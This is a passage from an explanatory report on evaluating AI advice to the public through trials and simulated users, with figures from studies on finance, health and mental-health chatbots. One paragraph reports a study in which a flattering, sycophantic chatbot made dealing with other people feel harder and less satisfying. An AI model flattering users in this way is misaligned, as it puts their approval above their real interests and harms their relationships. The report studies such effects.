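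About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Personal information raised the first figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. More than 60% of participants reported following even high-stakes advice.

The researchers combined ten measures of mood, health and well-being into one score. The table shows the difference between the advice groups and the hobby group in how much this score changed from baseline, with 95% intervals.

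| Group compared with the hobby group | Straight after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All advice | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Advice using personal information | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

Combined scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so these effects are very small. Talking about a problem made people feel slightly worse than talking about a hobby, but the difference soon disappeared. Advice that used personal information led to slightly higher well-being (by 0.05) at follow-up than advice that didn't, but not to higher well-being than the hobby chat.

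At follow-up, people who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, by 0.11. In the control group, people who followed suggestions about their hobbies had a similar advantage, 0.17, so the first difference doesn't show that the advice worked. Perhaps people who act on suggestions were already more ready to make changes, or more inclined to report good results.

The advice was very safe by the usual standards. An automated grader trained on expert ratings screened every message, and a later manual review found that only 0.09% of the model's messages were potentially harmful. The researchers had blocked those messages before anyone saw them. Most people said they followed the advice, but their well-being was no higher than if they had chatted about hobbies.

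The advice may still have been useful. No group went without a chatbot, and the hobby chat may have done people some good. Measuring overall well-being after three weeks could also miss specific or later benefits. If the model had persuaded Owen to keep £1,000 back, the benefit would have come when his daughter next fell ill, perhaps months later, and he could still pay the rent.

The finding that people follow advice is also less certain because Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own reports. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) measured an actual choice with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5. Participants talked to the model, another person or nobody, then decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a charity. They preferred the model's advice to a person's, but neither changed how much they chose to give. However, a donation depends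 partly on values, and people may be more open to advice about a problem they want to solve.

### Effects of repeated use

Some effects of advice may appear only after many conversations. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Chatbot users discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. The flattering version made dealing with other people feel harder and less satisfying. A rubric applied to one reply at a time could give every conversation a high score and miss this effect.

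*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports the opposite experiment, in which researchers paid people to stop using AI assistants. The 2,895 participants were all willing to stop for $40 a week, so the sample leaves out the people who value assistants most. The experiment covered every use of an assistant, so its result can't show whether advice was responsible.

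Random assignment is essential here. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned type of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

Users' opinions of a model can also change with repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model every day for five days. How competent, useful and close the model seemed to them depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. A rating after one conversation may therefore poorly predict what the same user will think a week later, and whether the advice helped is a separate question.

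### Trials that found a benefit

The clearest benefits come from programmes that treat a particular problem. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* compared a conversational AI programme for young adults' mental health with group therapy and a waiting list. Among people who started with clinical levels of depression, 46.5% of those using the AI no longer met the threshold afterwards, compared with 26.4% in group therapy. For anxiety, the figures were 56.5% and 10.4%. The AI group improved more than the waiting-list group on both conditions. Neither treatment significantly reduced post-traumatic stress symptoms.

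People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which may make them report less improvement. The comparison with group therapy is stronger evidence because both groups received treatment.

*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a wider review, found more mixed results. Across ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants, chatbots reduced symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Across eight studies of anxiety, the reduction was only 0.03 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The large effect on anxiety in the trial of young adults is therefore unusual and needs to be replicated.

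These results are compatible with those of Luettgau and colleagues. A course of treatment for people with symptoms is very different from one 20-minute chat with a member of the general public, and people who start out unwell have more room to improve.

Physical health can also improve as much with an AI coach as with a human one. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* includes a 2025 trial of 368 overweight adults with prediabetes. After a year, 31.7% of those in an AI-led programme and 31.9% of those with a human lifestyle coach had met targets for blood sugar, weight or physical activity. The lack of a difference is encouraging here because human coaching is an established treatment. The review classes the programme as "conversational/adaptive AI", a category that also includes systems without a language model.

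### Better ratings, similar results

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that measured both expert ratings and patient outcomes, although the model advised clinicians and not the public. The trial randomly assigned 52 of 103 clinical officers to receive a tool based on GPT-4o. The tool checked their notes during a consultation and suggested diagnoses and treatments. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

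Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations preferred the work done with the model. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the model as without it, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Yet treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the model group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The effect could plausibly range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

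The better plans may have helped a little, but the trial was too small to tell. The researchers had designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect when nearly all patients recover anyway. Clinicians also often ignored the model. When it raised its most serious alert, they followed only 19.5% of its advice in full, although experts considered about 92% of a sample of that advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate.

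Financial trials mostly measure what people choose, not how much money they end up with. In spring 2024, Choi, Kim and colleagues asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products, with a bonus that depended on performance (*Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 2026). Each participant then saw either a riskier portfolio by GPT-4 Turbo or a more cautious one by GPT-4o, and could revise their choice.

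About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final choices. For example, if one recommendation put 60% into risky products and the other 20%, the two groups' final allocations would differ by about 15 percentage points. The riskier advice raised both expected returns and risk, with no detectable difference in the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. A grader might reasonably give both recommendations full marks, even though they led people to take different amounts of risk, which matters to someone like Owen, who can't easily absorb a loss.

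Researchers can also calculate what would happen if people followed a model's advice. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) does this with prompts that real people wrote, and compares the advice with economic theory about saving and spending over a lifetime. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports research by Taha Choukhmane, who found that following such advice would bring people closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. One weakness was in adjusting spending after a shock to income, the problem Owen faces when his daughter is ill. These calculations assume that people follow the advice, but in the pension experiment, even people who revised their portfolios made only about half of the suggested change.

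### What trials cost and what they miss

Trials are slow compared with the release of new models. The Oxford study appeared 16 months after its last participant took part, and the pension study more than two years after its experiment. Developers can't wait that long to decide whether to release a model, and many users have moved on to another one by the time the results are published.

Trials also need many people when the models are similar. Suppose 20% of people in Owen's position fall behind on their rent with model A's advice and 18% with model B's. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need about 6,000 people per model. For rare outcomes such as hospitalisation and death, Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect in clinics like theirs.

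The Oxford researchers used written scenarios because they are quicker and safer than waiting for people to fall ill. But a participant reading about a headache isn't frightened or in pain. Real patients might describe their symptoms better because they can feel them, or worse because they are panicking, so the results could be wrong in either direction.

As with test scores, an average can hide harm to a few people. Suppose that in a trial, putting a last £1,000 towards a credit card instead of savings leaves 90 people like Ruth £200 better off each and ten people like Owen £400 worse off each. The average effect is

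(90 × £200 − 10 × £400) / 100 = £140.

Testers would conclude from the trial that the card advice works, although it harmed everyone in Owen's position. They can avoid this by recruiting enough vulnerable users and reporting those users' results separately.

Luettgau and colleagues looked for harm to individuals. In each group, about 6% to 8% of people developed clinical levels of depression or anxiety symptoms or became noticeably worse, with no sign of a difference between groups. However, the control group had only about 250 people. With rates near 7%, the margin of error for the difference is about three percentage points, so the researchers could easily have missed harm to one person in 100.

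### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to have a language model play the user. Testers can then run thousands of conversations in a day without putting anyone at risk, but the simulated users may not make the same mistakes as real people.

Bean and colleagues tested this by repeating their study with GPT-4o playing the patient. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right service 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients were either all right or all wrong about which service to use.

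The error in the average matters more because the simulation was also poor at identifying the scenarios that people find hard. For the choice of service, simulated and real scores were only weakly related. Among GPT-4o users, real people scored about three points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher. For naming conditions, the scores were unrelated.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 real people on 165 customer service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style, and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity. This made the tasks easier and pushed success rates above those with real people. The simulators also gave more positive feedback than real people did, so using them as graders would inflate the scores further.

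*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the inflation depends on the task, so testers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users made a model look better than it was on moderately difficult shopping tasks and worse than it was on hard ones. They were least accurate as stand-ins for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so applying the same correction to everyone would give the wrong score for these groups.

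A simulator can also write convincing messages and still get the mix of users wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore groups users' behaviour into types and compares how common each type is among real and simulated users. One type that matters for advice is the user who leaves out the decisive fact. A model playing Owen is told about his daughter's illness and, if it is as cooperative as the simulators in these studies, will probably mention it as soon as it is relevant. The real Owen might ask only about his card. Simulated users can still reveal obvious faults early, such as a model that never asks about emergencies, but testers need real people to find out how often a user like Owen would get the advice he needs.
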